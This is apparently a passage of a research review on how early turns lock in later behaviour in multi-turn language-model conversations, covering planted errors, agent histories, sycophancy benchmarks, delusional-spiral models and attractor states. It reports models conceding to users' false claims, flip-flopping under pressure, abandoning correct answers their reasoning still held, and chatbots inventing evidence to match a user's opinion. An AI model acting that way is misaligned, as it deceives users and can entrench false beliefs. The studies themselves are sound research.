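Nam and colleagues also trained three small models on prompts with planted mistakes, using reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Compared with the same training without mistakes, this raised accuracy by an average of 43% after planted replies and 60% after a user's error. Before training, Gemma2-2B scored 55.4% on ARC, a set of school science questions, with three planted mistakes in the prompt. Ordinary training raised this to 70.9%, and training with mistakes raised it to 88.3%.

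A model could achieve some of this by learning that any answer in the history is wrong. After training with mistakes, Gemma2-2B scored 33.8% on GPQA Diamond with planted errors in the history, but only 14.1% with no history. A model that ruled out the planted answer and guessed among the other three would score 33%. Planting correct answers would show whether the model had learned to judge earlier answers or only to avoid them.

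Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B to start again after rejecting a draft. Its score on the 2024 AIME problems when given a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, still below the 51.9% it had scored with no draft. But it also made less use of correct drafts.

The benefit was less consistent when the mistakes in the history were the model's own. Nam and colleagues let models attempt each question three times, with their earlier answers in view. On GPQA Diamond, Qwen3-4B scored 54.0% both before and after training with mistakes, while Gemma2-2B improved from 15.2% to 34.9%. Every model scored higher after three attempts than after one, but this is weak evidence against lock-in if a question counts as solved once any attempt succeeds, because the score then could not have fallen.

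### Errors outside the conversation

An agent is a model that carries out tasks with software tools, so its mistakes can also have effects outside the conversation. If an agent has entered $2,400 in a spreadsheet by mistake, changing the figure to $2,600 in the conversation history doesn't correct the spreadsheet.

*Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) reports that some practitioners recommend keeping failed actions in an agent's history so that the model stops repeating them. The evidence is mixed. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) reports that inserting failed actions into an agent's history lowered its success rate by about 6 percentage points in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. But in robot tasks reported in *LEAF* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 could see the full record of its failures and recovered from 24 of 57 failed first attempts on its second try and from 36 by its third.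 That record included camera images and a verdict on each attempt, so the model had new evidence that its approach had failed.

Agents recover less often when they must find their own errors. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) tested agents on long office-style computer tasks and found that the strongest models noticed at most 37.7% of their failures without prompting and left more than 76% uncorrected. An unnoticed error can persist even if nothing earlier in the text reinforces it.

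In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of an agent's record of its actions separately from the effect of the error it had saved. They paused agents at 319 points where one had saved a wrong value, and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue from there. With the original record, 50% of the next few values were correct at the end. This fell to 44% when a false record showed the agent saving the correct value while the wrong one remained in place. A note that described the mistake and gave the correct value raised the share to 66%, compared with 51% for a note of the same length with no useful information.

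A model that only copied values from its history should have done better with the false record, which contained the right value. The false record may have led the model to treat the work as finished and not return to it. But this explanation doesn't cover most of the loss, which was on other values. The experiment also can't separate the effect of truth from the effect of source, because the helpful note came from the user and the false record appeared as the agent's own action.

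In a second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues also varied the state of a database. They either kept or reversed a change that an agent had made to it. Separately, they showed the next model a receipt reporting success or failure. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| State of the database | Success receipt | Failure receipt |
|---|---|---|
| Change absent | 28.5% | 45.4% |
| Change present | 48.9% | 38.5% |

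The same success receipt that helped when it was true did harm when it was false. When given a false failure receipt, Claude Sonnet 5 often repeated a change that was already in place. In runs where that change had added an entry, the model created a duplicate 51% of the time. The receipts differed in wording as well as truth, which may explain part of the result.

The urn model predicts that deleting a language model's replies restores its earlier odds, but this assumes that nothing else has changed. An agent with a cleared history would still find the $2,400 figure in a file and might reasonably build on it. Editing the history can test for lock-in in an agent only if the experimenter also restores the files and databases to their earlier state.

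## Sycophantic concessions and the user's part

In the budget conversation, the user objects to a correct figure of $2,600 and the model changes it to $2,400. Suppose the user then objects to the rent total, which is also correct, and the model changes that too. The first concession may have made the second more likely, which would be carryover. Or the model may be equally likely to concede each time this user objects, in which case the two concessions are connected only because the user kept objecting.

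Differences between questions can also make concessions cluster. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) asked eight models 200 questions and followed each with three increasingly direct messages pushing a particular answer. By the last reply, the models had adopted that answer in 1.3% of conversations about settled facts, 29.7% of those about logic puzzles that take many clues to check, and 77.0% of those about personal choices. In pooled data like these, a model that has conceded once will look much more likely to concede again, even if no concession affects the next. This is the same confound as the hidden coin in the discussion of urns, and only an intervention can rule it out.

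### Asking again after the pressure stops

An experimenter could let the model concede, then have the user drop the subject for a few turns before asking neutrally for the monthly income. Copies of the conversation would differ only in their history.

| History before the neutral question | What frequent answers of $2,400 would suggest |
|---|---|
| Objection and concession | The answer persists, for an unknown reason |
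| Objection, with a neutral reply in place of the concession | The user's old claim is enough |
| The model's $2,400, with no objection | The model's own text is enough |
| Neither | The model makes this mistake anyway |

Comparing the first two rows matters most. If $2,400 reappears equally often in both, the concession has no effect beyond that of the user's claim. In another version, the user would object to the rent total instead of asking about income, which would test whether conceding on one subject makes the model concede on others.

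*Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) comes closest to this experiment. Seven open models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights answered 500 multiple-choice questions from each of two collections. A user argued for a wrong answer with growing insistence, then told the model to ignore those arguments and answer from factual knowledge. Shnaidman compared the probability of the wrong answer after this instruction with its probability in a clean conversation.

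Some of the effect often remained after the user withdrew the pressure. On a set of difficult questions, Mistral-7B's average probability for the wrong answer rose from 0.09 to 0.92 under pressure and then fell only to 0.75. But on questions about common misconceptions, Qwen2.5-7B's average rose from 0.10 to 0.93 and then fell to 0.11.

When the user said outright that the earlier claim was wrong, only 2 of the 14 combinations of model and question set returned to normal, whereas deleting the history restored all 14. These counts exaggerate the difference. A combination counted as normal only if it passed five strict tests at once, so one that had mostly recovered could still fail. Deleting the history was almost certain to work because it leaves nearly the same text as the clean conversation.

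Shnaidman also removed the pressure one step at a time in five combinations with large effects. The excess probability of the wrong answer was 0.46 with the full history, 0.41 without the strongest push, 0.28 with only the weakest, and about zero with none. The mildest push alone accounted for more than half of the lasting effect. Each stronger push added less, as it would in an urn model, but this could also be because a probability that is already high has less room to rise.

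The histories contained both the user's claims and the model's replies, and Shnaidman acknowledges that the experiment doesn't separate their effects. It therefore lacks the second row of the table. In a control where the false answer appeared without pressure from the user, the excess was 0.05 to 0.17, compared with 0.30 after pressure. Mentioning the answer therefore explains at most about half of the effect, and the rest could come from the user's insistence or the model's own concessions.

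### An answer at rest and under pressure

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, took the opposite approach, keeping the model's earlier answer fixed and varying what the user said next. Eleven commercial models judged whether the narrator of a short moral story had acted wrongly. The researchers then replayed each answer, followed either by a line of pushback and a request to answer again, or by the request alone to measure how often answers changed without pushback.

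Huang and Zhang used a model with no memory of its answer as a baseline. If a model calls an action wrong in 80% of fresh attempts (an invented figure), a memoryless model that had just called it acceptable would switch 80% of the time. When Huang and Zhang planted a verdict that went against the model's usual view, without a rationale, models switched only 0.53 times as often as this baseline, or about 42% of the time in the example. When the planted answer included a rationale, models switched about 0.4 times as often as the baseline, or roughly 30% of the time.

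The rationale had much less effect once the user pushed back. When the planted answer matched the model's usual view, a rationale reduced the influence of a fairly confident opposing opinion by only 3.1 percentage points more than a bare verdict did. Filler of the same length that claimed careful thought but gave no argument produced much of the same reduction.

If this carries over to concessions, writing "You're right, I forgot about tax" would tend to make a model keep the lower figure while nobody questions it, but would do little to protect that figure from the next objection. However, Huang and Zhang planted these answers, and a concession made under pressure may be more or less stable. They also found a strong pull back towards the answer a model usually gives, which would work against many concessions.

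The missing experiment also needs a control for the extra turn. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) describes a suitable one, in which the user only mentions having looked at the question again that evening. Comparing the model's answers after this turn with its answers after the user states an opposing opinion shows how much of the change comes from pressure.

### Flips in both directions

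If a concession locked in, a model would change sides at most once in a conversation. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) introduced SYCON Bench, a benchmark that measures how long a model holds the expected position before first leaving it (turn of flip) and how many times its position changes from one reply to the next (number of flips). In the debate test, the researchers gave each model a side on one of 100 topics and had the user answer each of its first four replies with the same message, which begins "I do not agree with your argument".

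With five replies, a model can flip at most four times. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 2.63 flips, so at least 54% of its debates must have had two or more. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 1.94. Larger models rarely flipped at all (GPT-4o averaged 0.08 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.25), so their results provide little evidence about what happens after a concession. All these models are now old.

Qwen2.5-7B's figure is also higher than independent choices would produce, since a model that took its assigned side with the same probability in every reply would average at most two flips. The user's script may explain the excess. Once the model has switched to the user's side, "I do not agree" becomes an objection to the new position, and a model that gives way to every objection will switch back. The result is evidence against lock-in and for yielding afresh each time, at least in this model. A user who kept stating a definite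 view would provide a better test. Some of the flips may also be less than a full change of sides, because a neutral reply counts as leaving the assigned side.

In Yang and colleagues' study, users kept pushing the same answer. Models endorsed that answer at some point in 16.5% of conversations, but at the last turn in only 13.2%. So in about a fifth of the conversations where the model conceded, it no longer endorsed the answer at the end, even though the user was pressing harder by then.

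Some evidence points in the other direction. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, SycEval, as showing that models often keep agreeing with the user after they first yield. But SycEval used a chain of escalating rebuttals, so the models could have kept agreeing because the pressure continued.

### Longer and more varied pressure

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) extended the pressure to 25 turns. Another language model played a stubborn, mistaken user who read each reply and chose one of 24 tactics for the next message. A run ended when the tested model collapsed, meaning it asserted the user's false claim as its own view. The table shows the cumulative percentage of 100 false-premise questions on which each model had collapsed.

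| Model | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 15 | Turn 20 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 93 | 96 | 97 | 97 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 76 | 85 | 90 | 92 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 62 | 70 | 72 | 74 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 45 | 53 | 58 | 65 |

These figures include 2 to 8 questions per model on which the first reply already lacked the correct position. Models held out better on questions built around stereotypes, and GPT-5.6 Terra went from 0% at turn 5 to 20% at turn 25.

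The totals can only rise, so the questions on which a model had not yet collapsed are more informative. Claude Sonnet 5 had 58 of these after turn 5 and collapsed on 34% of them by turn 10. It collapsed on 21% of the remainder in the next five turns, and on about 7% in each of the last two blocks. The risk fell as the conversation went on, although the user kept finding new arguments.

One explanation is that the questions whose answers are easily shifted drop out first. Another is that each firm reply makes the next more likely, which would be increasing returns in favour of the correct answer. Both explanations fit the curve. To test between them, an experimenter could make two copies of a conversation at turn 10, replace the model's firm replies with neutral ones in one copy, and send the same next objection to both.

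Since every run stops at the first collapse, SPINE can't show whether a full concession lasts. Its data on partial concessions count against a snowball effect, because a weakening of the model's position didn't reliably predict a later collapse. Tang and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning at the moment of collapse, where it was available. In 50% to 89% of cases, depending on the model and type of question, the reasoning still contained the correct position even though the reply abandoned it.

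The content of a user's challenge seems to matter more than repetition. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), nine models graded texts, for example as safe or unsafe, and then faced ten turns of challenge. When the user repeated one mild tactic, the models kept about 80% of their verdicts, with little change after the second turn. With a 10% chance of giving way at each turn, they would have kept only 35% after ten turns. When another language model challenged the verdicts and adapted its arguments to the conversation, the share kept fell from about 80% after one turn to about 50% after ten.

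The plateau therefore rules out the simplest account of pressure, in which every objection has the same independent chance of success. It fits a mixture in which some verdicts are easy to shift and others can't be shifted at all by a given tactic. The graders worked on cases chosen to be borderline, which exaggerates how often their verdicts change under mild pressure.

### When changing an answer is correct

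A persistent user may also supply a good argument. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues object in *FIGS* (2026) that SycEval counts every change of answer as sycophancy and that SYCON Bench doesn't distinguish giving in from updating for good reason. Counts of changed answers can therefore overstate how often models make sycophantic concessions.

The FIGS benchmark scores resistance to pressure and acceptance of new evidence separately. For example, a team lead claims that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. The model should hold its position if the user only asks it to take their side, but should change its view if the user produces a verified message in which the colleague admits it. With an ordinary prompt, eight models broke the rule against giving way to pressure in an average of 33% of the sycophancy scenarios. None broke the rule about accepting new evidence in any run.

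User pressure alone would produce the pattern that leads Pulipaka and colleagues to conclude that sycophancy builds over turns. Of the failures they cite, 94% came after the first reply. But each conversation has five replies, so 80% would come after the first if failures were spread evenly, and the user had hardly begun to push by the first reply.

Huang and Zhang's arithmetic questions show that counting how often a model changes its answer can hide whether it is mainly correcting itself. After a fairly confident opposing opinion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 51 percentage points more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one, largely because it redid the calculation. Claude Haiku 4.5 was 16 points more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one.

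### Feedback through the user

The tests so far use scripted or simulated users whose beliefs don't change. A real user who hears that $2,400 is right may become surer of it and object more firmly if the model later returns to $2,600. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical model of this feedback in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* to explain cases in which people became confident of outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots.

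In their model, a claim is either true or false, and the user begins by thinking both equally likely. Let *b* be the user's current probability for the truth. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, which is the true one with probability *b*.
2. The chatbot privately sees two pieces of evidence, each of which points to the truth with probability 3/5.
3. With probability π, the chatbot reports evidence for whatever the user just said, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it honestly.
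4. The user assumes that the chatbot is impartial and updates by Bayes' rule. A report that favours the truth multiplies the odds of the truth by 3/2, and a report against it multiplies them by 2/3.

The chance that a report favours the truth is therefore

πb + 0.6(1 − π).

If π is 0.5, this equals one half when *b* is 0.4. Above 0.4 the user tends to drift towards the truth, and below it towards the falsehood. Two misleading reports at the start lower *b* from 0.5 to 0.31, which is below the tipping point. This tipping point is like the point where an urn function crosses the diagonal with a slope above 1.

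For a user who is almost certain of the falsehood, *b* is close to zero and the chance of a report favouring the truth is 0.6(1 − π). If π, the level of sycophancy, exceeds 1/6, this chance falls below one half and a deceived user may never recover. At lower levels, honest reports would eventually correct the user's belief, though perhaps not within an ordinary conversation.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy (π) and counted how often the user became at least 99% confident of the falsehood, which takes twelve more misleading reports than truthful ones. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It happened significantly more often when π was only 0.1, and in half of conversations when π was 1. A chatbot that invented evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion, misled users less often at every level. So responding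 to the user's opinion does harm beyond that of the false reports themselves.

The chatbot in this model has no memory and responds only to the user's latest opinion, so earlier turns affect its replies only by changing what the user believes. The conversation can still lock in, and opening a new chat wouldn't help, because the user would bring the belief along. An experiment with scripted user messages would miss this effect, because the messages wouldn't change in response to the chatbot's replies.

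Forcing the chatbot to report only real evidence reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. When the user holds the false belief, at least one of the two pieces of evidence supports that belief 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), so a chatbot can still mislead by choosing which facts to mention.

Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how sycophantic it is. These users went wrong far less often, but when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, they still went wrong significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. At higher values of π, the sycophancy became easy to detect.

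The title's claim about ideal Bayesians is strongest for these informed users, because the first kind of user reasons correctly but from a false assumption. But informed users are well protected. If someone starts at even odds and updates with a correct model of the chatbot, the chance of ever reaching 99-to-1 odds in favour of a falsehood is at most 1 in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy the user considers possible. This follows from the martingale property. Real people may do much worse, but they may also do better because they can check a claim with someone other than the chatbot.

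An experiment with real users could measure this feedback directly. At the user's first mistaken objection, the experimenter would randomly decide whether the model concedes or politely holds its position. The user would then rate their confidence, and the model would later restate the correct figure. If users who had received a concession objected to the restatement more often, part of the pressure for the second concession would have come from the first. The experimenter would have to tell everyone the correct answer afterwards.

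### Populations and model releases

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar loop on a much larger scale. Developers train new models partly on what users write, users adopt beliefs from those models, and the next models learn those beliefs from users' writing. Lock-in here means a belief becomes dominant and persistent across a population. The loop runs over many model releases, so the weights change too.

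Their formal model has one language model and N − 1 users, all estimating the same unknown number. Each user makes noisy measurements and also learns from the language model, which learns from the users. The language model gives weight λ₁ to each user's belief, and each user gives weight λ₂ to the language model's belief. The users and the language model treat each other's beliefs as independent evidence, although those beliefs partly reflect their own earlier ones.

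A round trip from the users to the model and back multiplies this recycled confidence by

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂.

If the product is above 1, recycled confidence grows exponentially while new measurements add only a fixed amount at each step, so early errors dominate and the group becomes certain of a wrong number. If the product is 1 or less, the group converges on the truth. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 in both directions are enough for lock-in. The result depends on people never noticing the double counting, much as the first user in Chandra and colleagues' paper never suspects flattery.

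Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano were given opinions taken from Reddit and repeatedly consulted an "authority" that had read all their opinions. On each of four topics, the group's opinions converged near one extreme. Copies of one model may converge more easily than people because they share tendencies.

Their evidence from real use comes from WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations recorded over a year. They measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, particularly on morality, politics and religion. On these subjects, variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend also turned downwards at all three dates when the site switched to a new model version. In a separate analysis of heavy users, all six measures of variety fell after such switches, but only two did so by a statistically significant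 amount.

Variety can fall without a false belief becoming locked in, and a new version can change what people write for reasons unrelated to the loop. For example, it may be better at certain tasks and so attract more requests of that kind. Qiu and colleagues regard this evidence as preliminary and propose randomised trials, perhaps with a browser extension that alters the chatbot's replies for some users.

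## Short memory, mean reversion and attractors as rival explanations

A model that produces ten monthly tables in a row may only be copying its latest reply each time, or it may keep returning to a habit it acquired in training. In either case, the first table has no lasting influence. In a Pólya urn, by contrast, the first draw affects the hundredth as much, on average, as it affects the second. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter needs to know how the effect of an early reply changes over the conversation.

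### Copying the last reply

A Markov chain is a random process in which the next state depends only on the present one. For the budget conversation, the chances might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Latest table | Next table monthly | Next table weekly |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Weekly | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Mathematicians call this grid a transition matrix. Its trace is the sum of the two chances of staying put, here 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6. If the latest table made no difference, the two rows would be identical and the trace would be exactly 1. The excess over 1 is the matrix's second eigenvalue, λ, which is 0.6 here. (The first eigenvalue of such a matrix is always 1.)

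λ is also the gap between the rows, since the next table is monthly with probability 0.9 after a monthly one and 0.3 after a weekly one. Each further turn multiplies the gap by λ. Two turns on, the chances are 0.84 and 0.48, a gap of 0.36, and both are approaching 0.75. After t turns, the influence of the starting state is λᵗ. Even so, a run of monthly tables in this chain lasts ten replies on average, so a long streak is poor evidence of a long memory.

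In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) fitted chains of this kind to conversations with three open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B). Each model went through 100 conversations of 20 turns for each of six question sets. They recorded whether each reply showed a certain behaviour, such as a wrong answer or a refusal. They ordered the questions so that each resembled the one before, and also ran versions with the order shuffled. In addition, they ran a control on Llama that held the question fixed and tested two commercial models. The table gives the traces.

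| Behaviour | Similar questions in a row | Shuffled questions | Same question (Llama) | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer (Natural Questions) | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.14 | 1.10 |
| Wrong answer (TriviaQA) | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| Refusal (SORRY-Bench) | 1.57 | 1.09 | 1.17 | not tested | not tested |
| Refusal (Do-Not-Answer) | 1.59 | 1.04 | 1.05 | not tested | not tested |
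| Rejecting a hesitant user's right answer | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.20 | 1.23 | 1.40 |
| Accepting a confident user's wrong answer | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.05 | 0.99 |

The mean trace with similar questions was 1.31, so λ is 0.31 and the influence of one reply falls to about 0.3% after five turns. For refusals on SORRY-Bench, the trace was 1.57, so about 6% remains. In an urn model, a first reply with an effect of 0.31 would still have an average effect of 0.31 five turns later.

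A model can repeat a behavior often even when its previous reply has little effect on the next. On Natural Questions, 74% of wrong answers were followed by another wrong answer, which Simhi and colleagues describe as strong carryover. But 62% of right answers were also followed by a wrong one, because the questions were hard for these models. Wrong answers were therefore only 12 percentage points more common after a wrong answer than after a right one.

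In a strict Markov chain, replies from two or three turns back would have no influence of their own. To test this, the researchers measured how likely a behaviour was after k consecutive replies that showed it, then subtracted its likelihood when the earliest of those replies did not show it. The difference dropped sharply after the first turn back but stayed positive at two and three. In a Pólya urn that starts with N balls, this difference is 1/(N + k), so an urn that matched 0.31 at one turn back would give 0.24 at two and 0.19 at three. The sharp drop fits short memory better than the urn, but one turn of memory is too short to explain the positive differences at two and three turns back.

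### How much of the persistence comes from the questions

The first column of traces probably overstates the effect of the model's own replies. When similar questions follow one another, a model may refuse twice in a row simply because both requests are harmful. This is the hidden coin again, but with a bias that changes slowly during the conversation. Shuffling the questions cut the mean trace to 1.06. Simhi and colleagues conclude that carryover depends on a consistent topic, but the same drop would occur if similar questions had caused most of the persistence.

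Their fixed-question control helps to separate the two. They compared Llama's replies to the same question when its previous reply had shown the behaviour and when it had not. With this control, the two rates of repetition add up to between 1.03 and 1.20, with an average of 1.10, so λ is only about 0.1. On Do-Not-Answer, the sum for Llama is 1.05 with the control, whereas the three open models averaged 1.59 without it.

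The control may have weakened real carryover as well, because the researchers drew on 200 questions instead of up to 5,000 to get enough repeats, and neighbouring questions therefore resembled each other less. The earlier questions also still differed between the conversations being compared. Planting the previous reply, as other researchers did with wrong answers, would avoid both problems.

For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the traces ranged from 0.99 to 1.40. Simhi and colleagues left out the refusal sets for these models because the companies' own filters could have interfered. They also did not repeat the fixed-question control, so these figures may be too high for the same reason as the open models' figures.

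In the open models, the researchers also measured the angle between a model's average internal activity in replies with a behaviour and in replies without it. Across the 18 combinations of model and question set, larger angles went with higher traces (a rank correlation of 0.78), and the researchers describe the model as geometrically trapped. But when they shuffled the questions, most of the persistence disappeared while the angles stayed about the same. A large angle is therefore not enough to hold a model in one state.

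Short memory can still produce long-lasting effects if λ is close to 1. The counting error that Serval planted lasted because each new number was the previous one plus one. To distinguish such a chain from an urn, an experimenter could change only the latest reply after many consistent ones. This would redirect the conversation in a chain but barely affect it in an urn, where the many earlier replies would outweigh the changed one.

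### Returning to a usual level

A process is mean-reverting if it tends to move back towards a usual level after a disturbance. The two-state chain does this too, because the distance between the current chance of a monthly table and its long-run value of 0.75 shrinks by a factor of λ at every turn. Mean reversion is more general, since it applies to any quantity and doesn't require the model to copy anything.

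Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, proposed it as a model of how replies drift away from the user's original goal. They measured drift by the divergence D between the tested model's next-token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1 given the same conversation. D is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Their equation is

Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + g(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ,

where g is the systematic tendency to rise or fall from the current level, η is random noise, and δ is the effect of a correction such as a reminder of the goal. Without corrections, the equilibrium is the level at which g is zero.

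In one experiment, models rewrote a passage for eight turns under fixed rules, such as exactly three bullet points in a formal tone, while the user made requests that conflicted with those rules, such as asking for a personal anecdote. In another, models played customers with a set goal in simulated conversations with shops and airlines. The tested models, Llama 3.1 in two sizes and Qwen2-7B, are now old. Divergence went up and down but did not keep growing. In the customer conversations, reminders at turns 4 and 7 lowered average divergence by 6% to 12%.

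To look for a pull towards equilibrium, Dongre and colleagues fitted the line

ΔD = a + bD

to the rewriting data, where ΔD is the change from one turn to the next. A negative b means that high values tend to fall and low ones to rise, and the equilibrium is −a/b. For Llama-3.1-70B, a was 15.5 and b was −1.05, which gives an equilibrium of about 14.8.

A negative slope is weak evidence of a restoring force. Adding D to both sides turns the fitted line for Llama-3.1-70B into

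Dₜ₊₁ ≈ 15.5 − 0.05 Dₜ,

so the next value hardly depends on the present one. Unrelated random numbers scattered around 14.8 would also give a slope near −1, because an unusually high number is normally followed by a lower one. Without reminders, the three fitted slopes were −0.96, −1.05 and −1.43. These results suggest that each turn's divergence was nearly independent of the last, with no gradual return to equilibrium to observe.

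Eight turns give only seven changes, so the slopes are also imprecise. For Llama-3.1-8B with reminders, b was −2.44. Taken literally, this means that a value 1 above the equilibrium would move to 1.44 below it, then to 2.1 above it, and the swings would keep growing. Reminders also raised the fitted equilibrium of Llama-3.1-70B slightly, from 14.8 to 15.7, but lowered the other two.

These data can't rule out path dependence for a more basic reason. The average share of red across many Pólya urns stays level as draws accumulate, although each urn settles at its own share. A flat average across conversations could hide the same pattern. Divergence also measures only distance, not direction. If GPT-4.1 were equally likely to choose months or weeks, a model locked in to months and one locked in to weeks could be equally far from GPT-4.1, and both would appear to have the same equilibrium.

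A better test would start copies of a conversation at different levels and track the gap between them. With a slope of −0.5, for instance, mean reversion would halve the gap every turn, leaving about 3% after five turns. In an urn model, the gap would remain. The test needs a measure that distinguishes the two starting points, such as the share of replies that use months.

### One ending per model

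An attractor is a pattern that conversations approach from many different starting points. In an urn process, it is a point where the urn function crosses the diagonal with a slope below 1. An urn function can have several such points, and chance events early in a run then decide which one it reaches. Attractors count against path dependence only if a model has a single attractor that it reaches whatever happens early on. In that case, separate chats about rent, holidays and savings would all end in monthly sheets because of the model's training rather than the first table in each chat.

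In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) looked for such endings by having two copies of a model debate 20 topics, from school uniforms to the death penalty, for 20 turns each. One copy supported a statement and the other opposed it. A separate program converted each reply into 384 numbers that represent its meaning and style. Replies from different models started close together and moved apart, with each model's replies moving toward their own region. This also happened when both copies had neutral roles. Selected debates ended in similar places when rerun with three random seeds.

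The regions partly correspond to habits that a reader would notice. Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than any other model, while Grok 4.1 made the most rebuttals and agreed least. If these habits recur in every debate, an urn is the wrong model for them, because runs of the same urn end with different mixes of colors.

However, one statistic offered as evidence for separate regions can't support that claim. For each model, Ko and Geiping took the average squared distance between its final replies and those of the nearest other model, then divided it by the spread of the model's own final replies. They treated values above 1 as a sign of separation, and all eight models scored between 1.50 and 4.08. But the average squared distance between two groups equals the spread of the first, plus the spread of the second, plus the squared distance between their centres. The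 ratio is therefore always at least 1, and even two models with identical sets of final replies would score 2.

The silhouette score is a more informative measure. It runs from −1 to 1 and is high when items are much closer to their own group than to any other. Grouping the final replies by model gave 0.066, which is a weak pattern but stronger than chance. Grouping them by topic gave −0.032, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers had already subtracted each topic's average from its replies. Subtracting the averages makes styles easier to compare, but it also removes much of what the different starting points contributed.

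If every debate approached the same point, replies on different topics should also become more alike. This happened in only three of the eight models. In the other five, the spread across topics grew by 31% to 158%, so their endings still depended on the subject. A model's region seems to be a broad range of styles that allows many different conversations. Two budget chats could end in the same tone even if one budgets by the month and the other by the week.

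The other participant also affects the ending. When two different models debated, their final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than when each had debated a copy of itself. The figure ranged from −1.3% to 68.0% across pairs. Claude Haiku moved about a quarter of the way towards its partner's usual ending, and GPT-4.1 nano moved about two thirds. A user may also draw a model away from its usual pattern, so an ending found when a model talks to a copy of itself may not appear in ordinary chats.

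### Endings in open-ended dialogue

When a conversation has no set topic, some models end up in a far more distinctive state. Anthropic first reported that copies of Claude talking freely to each other drift towards lavish gratitude and abstract spiritual language, a pattern it called the "spiritual bliss" attractor. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) looked for this pattern in seven models. Two copies of each model exchanged 60 messages, beginning with "Hello!", in five dialogues.

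Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reached the state before the dialogue was half over and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. Each model's five dialogues amount to reruns from the same start, and they mostly ended alike. In the six models that Lopez-Sola and colleagues went on to survey, 21 of 30 dialogues ended in the state. The four susceptible models account for at most 20 of those, so at least one came from a model that mostly did not reach the state.

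Lock-in requires that other lasting states were possible at the start, so a dialogue that enters this state and never leaves is not necessarily locked in. For the four susceptible models, there is little sign that other lasting states were possible. Every dialogue opened with the same greeting and instructions, so the experiment doesn't show whether a different opening would have led to a different state. Starting with a few dry, practical exchanges would test that.

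Real conversations may lead the same model to several states. In *Mapping LLM attractor states*, an exploratory post on the forum LessWrong, Bricknell (2026) gave 1,000 long conversations to DeepSeek V3 and asked it after each one what it was feeling. The answers fell into five clusters. A simple statistical model could partly predict the cluster from the conversation, with a kappa score of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This shows that the answer depends on the content of the conversation, as one would expect, and sexual conversations, for instance, tended to produce sensual answers. Bricknell did not continue the conversations to see whether the states lasted, and all the answers came from one unusual question.

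### Two stances that last

In one experiment, conversations that started differently remained different. *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning* (Chen, 2026) studied how far a model encourages a user to depend on it, from directing the user towards friends, family or professional help to presenting itself as the user's only support.

Chen used a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, to make the model take one of these stances for several turns. Chen then replaced it with a generic prompt and continued both conversations with identical neutral messages. To measure the stance without affecting it, Chen copied the conversation at each stage, added a neutral question, scored the reply and discarded the copy. The longest conversations had 36 turns.

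The two stances stayed about 60 points apart on a 100-point scale. The difference stopped growing after about six turns, and shuffling the turns that had established a stance did not remove it. When later messages shifted a stance, it barely moved back while those messages remained in the history, but it did return when Chen deleted them.

None of the rivals fits this result well. Under short memory, the neutral turns should have erased the difference, and deleting older messages should have had little effect. Mean reversion and a single attractor would both have brought the conversations together. A Pólya urn fits much better because it depends on the counts of balls and not their order, has no pull towards any particular mixture, and loses a ball's effect when the ball is removed. It also roughly reproduces the early levelling-off. In an urn that starts with one ball for each stance, six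 replies in favour of one stance raise its chance from 1/2 to 7/8, and six more raise it only to 13/14.

The same study also found short memory and mean reversion. In short conversations, a test that moved the stance up and then down found a single equilibrium in both models tested. The pull of a single assertion fell by about 80% per turn (λ ≈ 0.2). The effect of one remark may therefore fade quickly, while the effect of a stance repeated over several turns does not.

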